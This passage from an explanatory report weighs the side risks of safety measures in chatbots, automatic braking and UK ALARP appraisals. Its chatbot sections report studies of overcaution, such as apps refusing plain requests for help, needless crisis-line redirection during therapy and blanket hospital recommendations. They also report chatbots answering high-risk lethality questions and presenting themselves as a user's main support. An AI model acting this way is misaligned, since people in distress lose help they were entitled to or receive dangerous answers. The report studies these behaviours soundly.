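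In the survey, participants rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and users 3.64, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. The difference could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the long-term effects (4.07) better than the short-term effects (3.49).

Interviews like these can show that a kind of harm exists and how it happens. A designer who assumed that a crisis number could do no harm now has a reason to doubt it. But interviews with 16 volunteers can't show how common the harm is, or whether refusals hurt more people than they help. The survey's examples came mostly from news stories and Reddit, where people tend to report bad experiences, and nobody tracked the participants' health. The study also couldn't include anyone who had died, whether after a harmful answer or after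 a refusal.

### Missed dangers and needless redirection

Researchers have counted both errors in larger tests. In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to five chatbots (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026). They asked each chatbot every question 100 times through its public app and 100 times through its interface for software developers, which gave them 30,000 replies. Thirteen clinicians had earlier rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly.

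The table is calculated from their results for the public apps. The last column covers four plain requests for help, such as asking for advice about one's own suicidal thoughts or a suicidal friend.

| App | Very-high-risk questions answered | High-risk questions answered | Requests for help answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6% | 41% | 98% |
| Claude | 0% | 61% | 100% |
| Gemini | 14% | 85% | 98% |
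| Grok | 3% | 18% | 38% |
| Llama | 0.2% | 38% | 95% |

Gemini's app missed the most dangers, and nearly all its direct answers to very-high-risk questions were to one question about lethality. Grok's app erred in the other direction by never directly answering users who described suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, though the same company's model did so every time through the developer interface. Cantor and colleagues counted a reply that declined and pointed elsewhere as no answer, so some of these users may still have received a link to a helpline.

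In most of the apps, extra safeguards reduced the risk they targeted. The five apps together answered 4.6 per cent of the very-high-risk questions, compared with 24.8 per cent through the developer interface. Claude's, Gemini's and Llama's apps each answered fewer of these questions than the same company's model did through the developer interface, and still answered at least 95 per cent of the requests for help. Gemini's reduction was small, from 16 to 14 per cent. ChatGPT's app answered 6 per cent of the very-high-risk questions, while the model behind the developer interface answered almost none. The strictness of Grok's app had some effect, since it answered fewer high-risk questions than the others, but Llama's app was safer on the very-high-risk questions and far more willing to help.

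A chatbot built for mental health can be even stricter. *Beyond Simulations* reports that one called Ash never directly answered 20 of the same 30 questions. Clinicians had rated only 11 of the 30 as high or very high risk, so at least nine of those 20 were less risky.

*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which three chatbots judged the suicide risk of American veterans. Compared with clinicians, the chatbots underrated the most urgent cases and overrated the least urgent, so a single chatbot can make both errors. One of them, GPT-4o, recommended hospital care for every veteran.

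Suhas and colleagues looked for needless redirection during therapy. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for trauma, the patient recounts a memory in detail and stays with the distress until it lessens. The researchers gave four models 250 moments from simulated sessions and had three other models judge the replies. The judges flagged 274 cases in which a model brought up crisis lines or emergency services during an exercise that didn't call for them. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accounted for 139 of these and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for two. When one patient was recalling a hostage situation, Gemini told the patient to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

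These counts are rough, because the judges agreed only moderately about crisis resources and more than one judge may have flagged the same reply. Still, the difference between 2 and 139 suggests that a model can learn to tell a painful memory from an emergency.

### What happens after the referral

In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots to test how the chatbots respond when a user declines a referral to outside help. Each conversation began with the user stating suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot suggested outside help, the scripted user declined, up to ten times, and then changed the subject.

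In 99.7 per cent of the conversations, the chatbot suggested outside help in its first reply. The chatbots differed greatly in what they did once the user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped suggesting help after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten refusals. The table shows how often four of the chatbots responded in each way to these refusals.

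| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Asked what was stopping the user from getting help | Offered to keep talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2% | 2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83% | 97% | 1% | 98% |
| GLM 5.3 | 29% | 80% | 12% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A chatbot that repeats a phone number ten times without asking whether the person is safe comes close to ending the conversation. But one that stops suggesting outside help may become a substitute for it. The chatbots that stopped soonest were the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80). Suicide-prevention training for the public teaches people to ask what is keeping a suicidal person from getting help, but only 2 per cent of the replies that urged outside help asked this.

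The script used the same wording every time and ran through the developer interface, so the public apps may behave differently. Still, the chatbots were nearly uniform in the first referral, which California's law requires of companion chatbots. They varied widely in what they did next, which Nepal and colleagues say current laws don't address.

Most evidence about what people do after a referral comes from settings other than chatbots. Nepal and colleagues cite research showing that only a minority of people who see a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide go on to call. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes towards it but not, on average, their behaviour. People with the worst symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. A company therefore can't assume that a person has been helped because its chatbot referred them.

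If most people don't call, what the chatbot does next matters more. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients who revealed one risk factor after another, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, to an open model called OLMo-2-32b. The model nearly always expressed sympathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but it invited the client to say more in only 14 per cent of its 829 replies. By the seventh disclosure, it was about a sixth as likely to do so as at the first. Yet clinical research suggests that asking about suicide doesn't put the idea in someone's head and may reduce such thoughts.

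### Why one harm is easier to see

When someone dies after a chatbot gives a harmful reply, the family can read a transcript with the company's name on it, and a lawyer can put it before a court. If the chatbot turned the person away instead, the transcript ends with a crisis line number, and the company appears to have done the right thing. More often, a person who is turned away doesn't die but feels worse or stops asking for help, and nobody records that.

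If a chatbot's refusal to help someone in distress led to a suicide, Graham and Wiener would call this a risk offset. Risk offsets usually show up in the same statistics as the target risk, but this one doesn't, because death records don't show whether a person who died by suicide had first sought help from a chatbot and been refused.

The difference in visibility can distort a company's decision threshold. As with braking, the best threshold is F / (F + M), where M is now the harm of carrying on a conversation that the chatbot should have redirected, and F the harm of redirecting one needlessly. But suppose the company bears only a share a of the first harm, through lawsuits and bad publicity, and a share b of the second. Its own threshold is then

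bF / (bF + aM)

If M is 99 times F, as in the braking example, the right threshold is 1 per cent. If the company bears half of the visible harm (a) and a hundredth of the hidden harm (b), its threshold for redirecting will be about one in 5,000. These numbers are invented, but the company's threshold will be below the right one whenever b is smaller than a.

Companies also have a reason to err toward continuing these conversations, since they want people to keep using their products. This incentive may matter more once the chatbot has shown the crisis line. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one was quicker to stop suggesting outside help, although they could not tell why.

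### The case for strict filters

A harm that is hard to see isn't necessarily large, and there are good reasons for chatbots to be strict anyway. Death is irreversible, while someone a chatbot turns away can often try again or find a person to talk to. A chatbot also can't go to a user's home or stay with them until help arrives. Dependence is another danger, especially for teenagers. Some of the users Tang and colleagues interviewed described their chatbot as a friend, and having one always available can make it easier to avoid other people.

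The advice chatbots give may also be poor. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models real social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. On posts from a Reddit support forum, another model flagged 18 to 64 per cent of replies, depending on which model wrote them, for at least one problem, such as ignoring what the person had said or giving wrong information. Three of the eight models refused to answer a noticeable share of posts, while the rest hardly ever refused.

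Making the models more willing to talk did not make them safer. When the researchers added labels identifying the signs of suicide risk in each Reddit post, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 13 to 1 per cent, but the share of its replies that had a problem rose from 56 to 72 per cent. A strict filter is easy to defend if the alternative to a refusal is a problematic reply.

Goel and colleagues also tried a third option. They worked with clinicians to write instructions for the model to acknowledge what the person had said, check whether the person was safe and help them reach support, with more urgency when the danger was greater. The instructions reduced problem replies significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the models that had refused most often also refused less. With the labels added, problems fell to between 2 and 3 per cent of replies to the Reddit posts.

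That would be a risk-superior move if it holds up in real use. But a language model did the scoring, each test covered a single reply, and nobody has shown that the people who wrote such posts would have been better off. Referring people early is still the safer choice for a model that handles these conversations badly, but when a model handles them well, the same strictness protects fewer people while turning away just as many.

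## Weighing added risk in an ALARP appraisal

HSE, the British safety regulator, has had a written rule for safety measures that move risk from one group of people to another. In its guidance on hazardous installations, it told inspectors to offset the added risk against the measure's benefits, "but only to the extent over which the duty holder exercises control". It gave the example of a chemical site that replaces a bulk tank with drums, which makes the neighbours safer but creates a new risk for the workers who change the drums. The pipeline operators' association UKOPA (2025) keeps a copy of an earlier version of the rule online. That version's example is a site that stores less of a dangerous substance and so needs more road tanker deliveries, which add risk for people along the route.

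HSE has since withdrawn the guidance on hazardous installations, and HSE (2025) announced a review of its general ALARP guidelines for inspectors. But the idea of weighing added risks does not depend on those documents. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which has set out its approach to decisions since 2001, HSE commits to examining the trade-off between reducing the target risk and increasing other risks for every option that has adverse consequences. HSE says it still relies on that framework and has not changed its principles.

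Most of the braking, robotaxi and chatbot cases arose in the United States, where ALARP has no legal force, so for those companies it is only a method of weighing risks.

### How far the cost may exceed the benefit

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a summary of HSE's views, turns the test of gross disproportion into a comparison. The duty holder may refuse a measure when

cost / benefit > disproportion factor

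The factor depends on how much risk people face before anyone adds the measure. HSE gave inspectors a figure for each end of the tolerable range. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide to the rules on major chemical accidents, covers risks outside that range.

| Level of risk before the measure | Disproportion factor |
|---|---|
| Broadly acceptable | Effectively zero if the site follows good practice, though it should consider cheap and obvious measures |
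| Just above broadly acceptable | At least 1, and possibly at least 2 |
| In between | A matter of professional judgement |
| At the limit of tolerability | At least 10 |
| Unacceptable | None: the duty holder must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost |

The "possibly 2" allows for uncertainty. Estimates of how often an accident happens can be wrong by a factor of ten, so a measure that seems to cost twice its benefit may cost no more than that benefit. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis list the starting points its nuclear inspectors had, which were up to 3 for workers, 2 for members of the public at low risk, and 10 for members of the public at high risk. None of these numbers is a legal limit, and the courts have not said what makes a disproportion gross.

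To compare lives with money, the appraisal also needs a value for preventing a death. HSE used about £1 million in 2001 and £1.65 million in 2008. It took the 2001 figure from the transport department, which now publishes its values in the *TAG data book*. The current value is somewhat over £2 million.

Valuing the prevention of a death at £1 million means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by one in 100,000. If 100,000 people each did so, together they would spend £1 million and expect one fewer death. The value is not the price of a particular person's life. For non-fatal injuries, HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives average costs per case, including the effect on the person's quality of life.

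### Why added deaths must come off the benefit

Neither the 1949 judgment nor HSE's drum example shows how to combine added risk with a disproportion factor, and the choice of method can change the result. Suppose a braking system costs £30 million a year and would prevent four deaths a year but cause 1.5 others, mostly among people who run into the back of the car. Suppose also that each death is valued at £2 million and that the level of risk warrants a disproportion factor of 5. There are three ways to combine these figures.

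| Treatment of the 1.5 added deaths | Cost | Benefit | Ratio | Result at a factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | £30m | £8m | 3.75 | Company must adopt it |
| Count them as a cost | £33m | £8m | 4.1 | Company must adopt it |
| Subtract them from the benefit | £30m | £5m | 6 | Company may refuse |

Counting the added deaths as a cost looks fair, since they appear in the sum at full value. But the factor multiplies only the benefit. Write a for the deaths prevented, b for the deaths added, C for the cost in money, v for the value of a death and F for the factor. If added deaths are a cost, the company must adopt the measure when

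C + v × b ≤ F × v × a

If they come off the benefit, it must do so when

C ≤ F × v × (a − b)

In the first version, a prevented death counts F times and an added death counts once, so if F is 5, a death the measure causes has a fifth of the weight of a death it prevents.

The error is easiest to see when the measure costs nothing. Suppose a free software update would prevent four deaths a year and cause six. Counting the six deaths as a cost gives £12 million against a benefit of £8 million, a ratio of 1.5. At a disproportion factor of 5, the company would have to install the update, even though it causes two more deaths a year than it prevents. The company would still have to install it if it caused 20 deaths a year, or 40 at a factor of 10. Subtracting the deaths caused from the deaths prevented gives a benefit of minus two, so the update fails at any factor.

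The disproportion factor exists to favour safety over money, so there is no reason to apply it to only one side when the choice is between one person's safety and another's. HSE's wording supports this reading, because the risk a measure adds is subtracted from its safety benefit, while the money it saves, such as the avoided cost of replacing damaged plant, is subtracted from its cost.

Discounting makes the error slightly worse. HSE discounts future costs by 3.5 per cent a year, but future safety benefits by only about 1.5 per cent, since people value safety more as they grow richer. At these rates, a death 20 years away keeps 74 per cent of its value if counted as a lost benefit, but 50 per cent if counted as a cost. Putting added deaths on the cost side and discounting them like money would therefore reduce their weight by another third.

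If the added risk is subtracted from the benefit, the company does not have to pay for the £30 million braking system. It is still free to install the system, which saves 2.5 lives a year overall.

### Who gains, who loses, and compared with what

An appraisal can subtract only the harms that someone has listed. To list them, HSE invents *hypothetical persons*, each representing a group that is exposed to the hazard in a particular way. Around a nuclear plant, one might be a child who never leaves the nearest house, and another might be someone who eats a lot of the local food most affected by the plant's discharges. HSE wants enough hypothetical persons to cover everyone exposed and every kind of harm.

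For a braking system, the list would include a driver following half a second behind and a motorcyclist, who has no airbag or crumple zone, as well as the pedestrian ahead and the car's passengers. For a robotaxi's fallback manoeuvre, it would include someone trapped under the car and a patient waiting for an ambulance in the next street. A chatbot company would list both the person a poisoner wants to harm and a parent whose child has swallowed tablets.

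An appraisal needs an estimate of the risk to each person on the list with and without the measure. The risk without it is the baseline, and HSE expects duty holders to judge every option, and every combination of options, against the same baseline. For an existing system, that is normally the current situation, according to HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003). For a new system, it is current good practice.

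Software makes it easy to let the baseline drift. A company that releases monthly updates may compare each version only with the previous one. If each of twelve updates adds 0.1 deaths a year among following drivers, each increase may look too small to matter, but together they add 1.2 deaths a year. Also comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the trend.

### Trying other thresholds

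The braking system above failed the appraisal with 1.5 added deaths, but that figure applies to one decision threshold. The same hardware could run at other thresholds for the same cost. The numbers below are again invented.

| Threshold for braking | Deaths prevented | Deaths added | Net | Cost / benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Low (the original) | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
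| Moderate | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| High | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 6.3 |

At the moderate threshold, the ratio falls below 5 and the company must buy the system. A duty holder who tested only the original threshold would have refused the system in good faith, and one who wanted to avoid the expense could deliberately choose a bad threshold. A refusal should therefore be based on the best setting the engineers can find.

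Moving the threshold of an installed system costs almost nothing. With no sacrifice to weigh, the disproportion factor does not apply, and the best threshold is the one with the largest net benefit.

### Testing combinations

HSE requires duty holders to adopt every option, or combination of options, that is reasonably practicable. On a chemical site, a fire wall and a gas alarm may do their work more or less independently. Two changes to a single trained policy often will not, since both alter the same decisions. Suppose engineers are considering three changes to a car:

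- A: lower the braking threshold.
- B: slow down whenever the camera's view is unclear.
- C: check for traffic close behind, and brake less sharply for doubtful obstacles if there is any.

| Change | Deaths prevented | Deaths added | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B alone | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| C alone | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| A and C | 3.9 | 0.3 | 3.6 |

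Measures A and B each pass on their own, but using both is worse than using A alone. They catch many of the same real hazards, so together they prevent five deaths rather than the seven expected from adding their separate benefits. Their false alarms also add up in fog, when a car already slowing for an unclear view brakes again for shapes it falsely detects. Measure C has little effect on its own, but combined with A it removes most of the harm A causes.

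Engineers can measure this as an *interaction*, the net benefit of the pair minus the sum of its members' separate net benefits. For A and B it is 2.0 − 4.5 = −2.5 deaths a year, and for A and C it is 3.6 − 2.6 = +1.0. Ten changes that can each be on or off make 1,023 combinations with at least one on. That is too many to study closely, but a company can run many of them on recorded drives or stored questions. Pairs that affect the same decision are a sensible place to start.

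An appraisal should also look for options like C before it settles any trade-off. With C added, A prevents 0.1 fewer deaths but causes 1.2 fewer. A better detector would reduce both risks, which is Wiener's risk-superior move. HSE's guide to chemical accidents gives operators two questions to ask: what more can I do to reduce the risks, and why have I not done it? "Because it would create another risk" is a good answer to the second question only if the operator has looked for a version of the measure that wouldn't create one.

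### Break-even calculations when data are missing

Often nobody knows how many deaths or injuries a measure adds. A break-even calculation turns the problem round and finds how large the unknown number would have to be to change the decision. Rearranging the rule for subtraction gives the most added deaths a measure can cause while the company still has to adopt it:

b* = a − C / (F × v)

For the £30 million braking system at its original threshold, b* is 4 − 30 / (5 × 2), or one death a year. If the system adds fewer than one death a year, the company must adopt it. If it adds between one and four, the company may refuse, although the system would still save lives overall. If it adds more than four, nobody should adopt it, even if it were free.

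An engineer therefore doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 1.2 or 1.8, since both lead to the same decision, but does need better data if it could be either 0.8 or 1.2. Other inputs can matter as much. If the value of preventing a death were £2.4 million instead of £2 million, the break-even point would rise to 1.5 added deaths, which equals the original estimate. HSE calls this kind of check a sensitivity analysis and expects one particularly from duty holders who want to show that a measure is *not* reasonably practicable.

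The method also works on Cruise's 2023 software update, which stopped its cars from pulling over after certain collisions. By the company's estimate, the update would prevent between one and ten serious injuries per 100 million miles. It would also leave some cars stopped in traffic, and the number of injuries this would cause is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that after ten minor collisions per million miles, cars now stay put when they could safely have moved, which makes 1,000 extra stops per 100 million miles. The update would then do more harm than good only if more than one in 1,000 of those stops led to a serious injury, using the low estimate of its benefit, or more than one in 100, using the high estimate. Records of human drivers who stop in the lane after a minor crash could show whether such a rate is plausible, and checking this is much easier than predicting the exact rate.

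When the evidence in an ALARP appraisal is poor, HSE wants duty holders to lean towards precaution and adopt any measure that looks reasonable. That works if the measure's only drawback is its cost. If the measure may itself kill people, advice to err on the side of safety does not tell the duty holder whether to adopt it. A wide range of estimates for added deaths is then a reason to start with a small trial, or to choose the option whose worst case is least bad.

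HSE also warns against "paralysis by analysis", using the need for more information as an excuse to put off a decision. A break-even figure helps avoid this too, because it shows when further study could no longer change the decision.

### Checking after release

Duty holders must keep their measures under review as knowledge and technology change. For a trained policy, this means counting the added harm as carefully as the target harm, which can take a long time. If a system has caused no deaths in n miles, the statistical "rule of three" gives about 95 per cent confidence that its true rate is below 3/n deaths per mile. Suppose a fleet drives a billion miles a year and the break-even point is one added death a year. The company would need three billion miles, or three years, without such a death to be that confident that the true rate was below break-even.

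More frequent events give an earlier warning. A carmaker could count each time the car braked hard for nothing with another vehicle less than a second behind. A chatbot company could ask a sample of refused users, a day later, whether they found an answer. It helps if the company decides in advance at what number it would withdraw the change, because afterwards some people will have reasons to explain the number away.

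If the appraisal counts against a measure, the remedy may be to loosen it, but HSE's guidance says that relaxing a control will be exceptional. One example it gives is new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought. Evidence that a control is itself hurting people should also count, since loosening it would lower the total risk. But a company that finds a filter expensive or unpopular has a motive to discover side effects, so its evidence for removing the filter should be at least as good as the evidence for installing it.

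### What medical device makers have to check

Medical device makers already work under ISO 14971, an international risk management standard that explicitly addresses the side effects of safety measures. The standard, last revised in 2019, also covers software that counts as a device. Manufacturers who follow it identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of the harm from each, and decide which risks need reducing. They should first try to make the design inherently safe, then add protective features such as alarms, and rely on warnings and training last.

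Once the manufacturer has chosen its controls, it must review whether they introduce new hazards or hazardous situations, and whether they change any risk it has estimated. Any new or increased risk goes through the same process as the original risks, and the manufacturer records the result in a file that an auditor can inspect. It then judges the remaining risk as a whole, and keeps collecting information once the device is in use.

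Air in the tube of a pump that delivers a drug into a vein can harm the patient, so the maker might add a bubble detector that stops the pump and sounds an alarm. A review of the detector should reveal two new dangers. It can interrupt a drug the patient can't do without, and it can sound so many false alarms that nurses stop responding. The maker might then have the detector ignore very small bubbles, or add a different alarm sound for the most urgent drugs. Each of these changes needs its own review.

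The standard ensures that someone asks whether a safety measure creates new risks, but not that they weigh those risks correctly against the ones it reduces. It sets no acceptable level of risk. The manufacturer writes its own criteria, and may find the old and new risks acceptable one by one without working out whether the measure reduces risk overall. The standard also applies only to medical devices, so it usually won't cover a general-purpose chatbot that answers health questions.

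Australia's rail regulator, ONRSR, has a similar check that is stricter in one respect. Under its *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021), a control is suitable only if it "does not introduce new and higher risks in the circumstances". Rail operators must also record why they chose or rejected each control they considered. Read literally, though, the test would allow a control whose new risk is slightly lower than the old one, however little it reduces risk overall. It would allow the braking system whether it added 1.5 deaths or 3.9.

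### Whether the control limit leaves out too much

HSE illustrates the control limit with a railway that raises fares. Some passengers may switch to cars, which are more dangerous, but HSE says the operator doesn't have to consider this. The fare is the only influence on people's choice of transport that the operator controls, so the operator also couldn't work out the overall effect on risk. HSE leaves such matters to the government.

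A robotaxi company decides where its car stops and how soon somebody moves it, and those decisions create the obstruction, even though the company has no say in which street an ambulance takes or how ill the patient is. HSE describes the relevant risks as those present in the conduct of an employer's undertaking, which the employer is in a position to eliminate or control. A stationary car in the path of an ambulance fits that description well. It is closer to the case of the tanker on the public road, which HSE counted, than to that of the rail passenger who buys a car.

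The rule is harder to apply to people whom a chatbot turns away. The company controls the refusal, its wording and whether it includes a crisis line's number, but not whether the user then rings the number or gives up. So the rule seems to include the immediate effect, such as a parent losing several minutes in an emergency, and to exclude much of what follows. The rail operator's other excuse, that it can't know the effect, is weaker for a chatbot company, which can try two wordings on different users and follow up with both groups.

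"To the extent" implies a matter of degree, and the degree can change the result. Let c be the share of the added harm that the company controls, so the appraisal subtracts only c × b. For the £30 million braking system, any c below two-thirds brings the counted deaths below the break-even point of one a year, and the company must adopt a measure that it could have refused if all the deaths counted. The free update prevents four deaths a year and causes six. If c is one half, the appraisal counts only three of those six deaths and gives an apparent gain of one life, so the company would have to install the update even though it would increase deaths by two a year.

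The limit is useful, however, because without it almost any company could escape a safety duty by pointing to remote effects. A railway could refuse to improve its signals by arguing that the expense would raise fares and push passengers onto the roads, which are more dangerous. An inspector would find this hard to disprove, and a court would struggle to say where the railway's responsibility stopped. Breaching these duties is a crime, so employers need to know what they are responsible for.

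Critics in the rail industry have been less willing to accept that trade-off. Kletz quotes the head of Railway Safety, an industry body, who wanted a law requiring regulators to assess the total effect of a new measure, including the effect of travellers switching to cars. He also describes little-used stations where HSE required a footbridge, costing several hundred thousand pounds, once trains became more frequent. Local transport authorities said this made extra trains too expensive, so people who might have used them kept driving.

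A duty holder can respect the limit and still do the calculation twice, once with only the harm it controls and once with all the harm it can foresee. The dispute over which harms to count matters only if the results differ. In that case, the duty holder should show both calculations to the regulator before acting, because only a public authority can deal with the harm outside the duty holder's control.

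### When one group's risk goes up

Subtracting the deaths a safety measure causes from those it prevents doesn't account for how the risk is distributed. Suppose a braking system prevents four deaths a year among two million pedestrians but causes 1.5 a year among 10,000 motorcyclists who regularly ride close behind cars that have it. Each pedestrian's yearly risk of death falls by two in a million, while each motorcyclist's rises by 150 in a million, or about one in 6,700. The system prevents a net 2.5 deaths a year, but it leaves a small group much worse off.

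HSE would not decide this on the total alone, because a British appraisal has to pass one test on the total and another on each group. HSE's upper limit for members of the public is a one in 10,000 risk of death per year, and the added risk alone would put the motorcyclists above it. Inspectors also consider risks to workers and to the public separately. The guide to chemical accidents accepts good practice as sufficient only if no group or individual is left with a relatively high risk that is not ALARP.

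Below the upper limit, the rules give less guidance. Some people hold that saving more lives is enough to justify a measure, since everyone has the same claim to be safe. Others think it is worse for a company to impose a new danger on someone than to leave an old one in place, particularly if that person gets nothing from the measure and never agreed to it. They would object less to the driver-side airbag, which protected most of the people it endangered, than to automatic braking, which gives little or no protection to a motorcyclist behind the car.

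One compromise is to give the losing group a disproportion factor of its own. HSE already raises the factor for people at higher risk, so there is some logic in using the larger factor for the harm done to them. If F₁ applies to those who gain and F₂ to those who lose, the most a company must spend becomes

C = v × (F₁ × a − F₂ × b)

With a factor of 5 for the pedestrians, 10 for the motorcyclists and 1.5 added deaths, the result is £10 million a year, compared with £25 million when both factors are 5. This is an extension of HSE's method, not part of it, and it can lead a company to reject measures that would save lives overall. A free measure that prevents four deaths a year and adds 2.5 would save 1.5 lives a year, but with these factors the bracket comes to 20 − 25, which is negative, so the company would not adopt it.

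Changing who bears the risk is usually better than arguing about how much weight to give it. A car that checks for a motorcycle behind it before braking hard for an obstacle it is unsure about keeps most of the benefit for pedestrians. A company that can't add this check yet could at least avoid selling the system where motorcycles are common.

### Side benefits, and fears that prove unfounded

In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), the legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz argued that risk tradeoff analysis was lopsided because judges, officials and academics looked for the side harms of regulation but paid little attention to its side benefits. An analyst who looks only for side harms will underestimate the good that rules do.

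American limits on car exhaust, which were meant to clean the outdoor air, show how large a side benefit can be. The catalytic converters that carmakers fitted also removed most of the carbon monoxide from the exhaust, so fewer people died by accident in garages and parked cars. Joshua Mott and colleagues estimated in a 2002 medical paper that about 11,700 such deaths might have been avoided by 1998. An analysis that covered only outdoor pollution and the converters' side harms would have left out these avoided deaths.

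The objection is right, so the calculation should also include the deaths that a measure prevents unintentionally. If s is the number of these deaths, the benefit becomes v × (a + s − b). Suppose the £30 million braking system also unintentionally saves 0.6 cyclists a year. The net benefit rises from 2.5 to 3.1 deaths prevented, the ratio of cost to benefit falls from 6 to 4.8, and the company must now adopt the system. HSE already counts some unintended gains, such as avoided evacuations and lower repair bills. It excludes others, including a better reputation and fewer damages claims, so a chatbot company could not count avoided lawsuits as a reduction in a measure's cost.

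A related complaint is that feared side harms often turn out not to exist. A well-studied example is the idea that cyclists who wear helmets take more risks. In *Bicycle Helmets and Risky Behaviour* (2019), Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of this idea. Eighteen found no support for it, three had mixed results, and two supported it. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krauss and Tickner, the critics of risk-risk arguments, examined 88 claims that regulators had acted against a minor or unreal danger, and accepted only four.

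That second study is more about needless regulation than side effects, so it bears on the question indirectly. It shows that people who complain about regulation are often wrong, which is a reason to ask them for evidence. In 2008, Graham and Wiener disputed the three researchers' later paper on trade-offs in the same journal. Whichever side counts cases, the result depends on which cases the researchers collect and how they classify them, and a side harm that nobody measured will be counted as one that didn't happen. The helmet studies mostly compared people who had chosen to wear a helmet with people who hadn't, and cautious people may be more likely to choose one.

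Most such fears may prove wrong, but that doesn't settle a particular case. If a feared side harm has a one in ten chance of being real and would add six deaths a year, the expected harm is 0.6 deaths a year, enough to change some of the decisions above. The fears about helmets depended on a guess about how cyclists would feel, whereas the fear about false braking rests on distances and reaction times that anyone can check, and Honda's drivers have already reported crashes.
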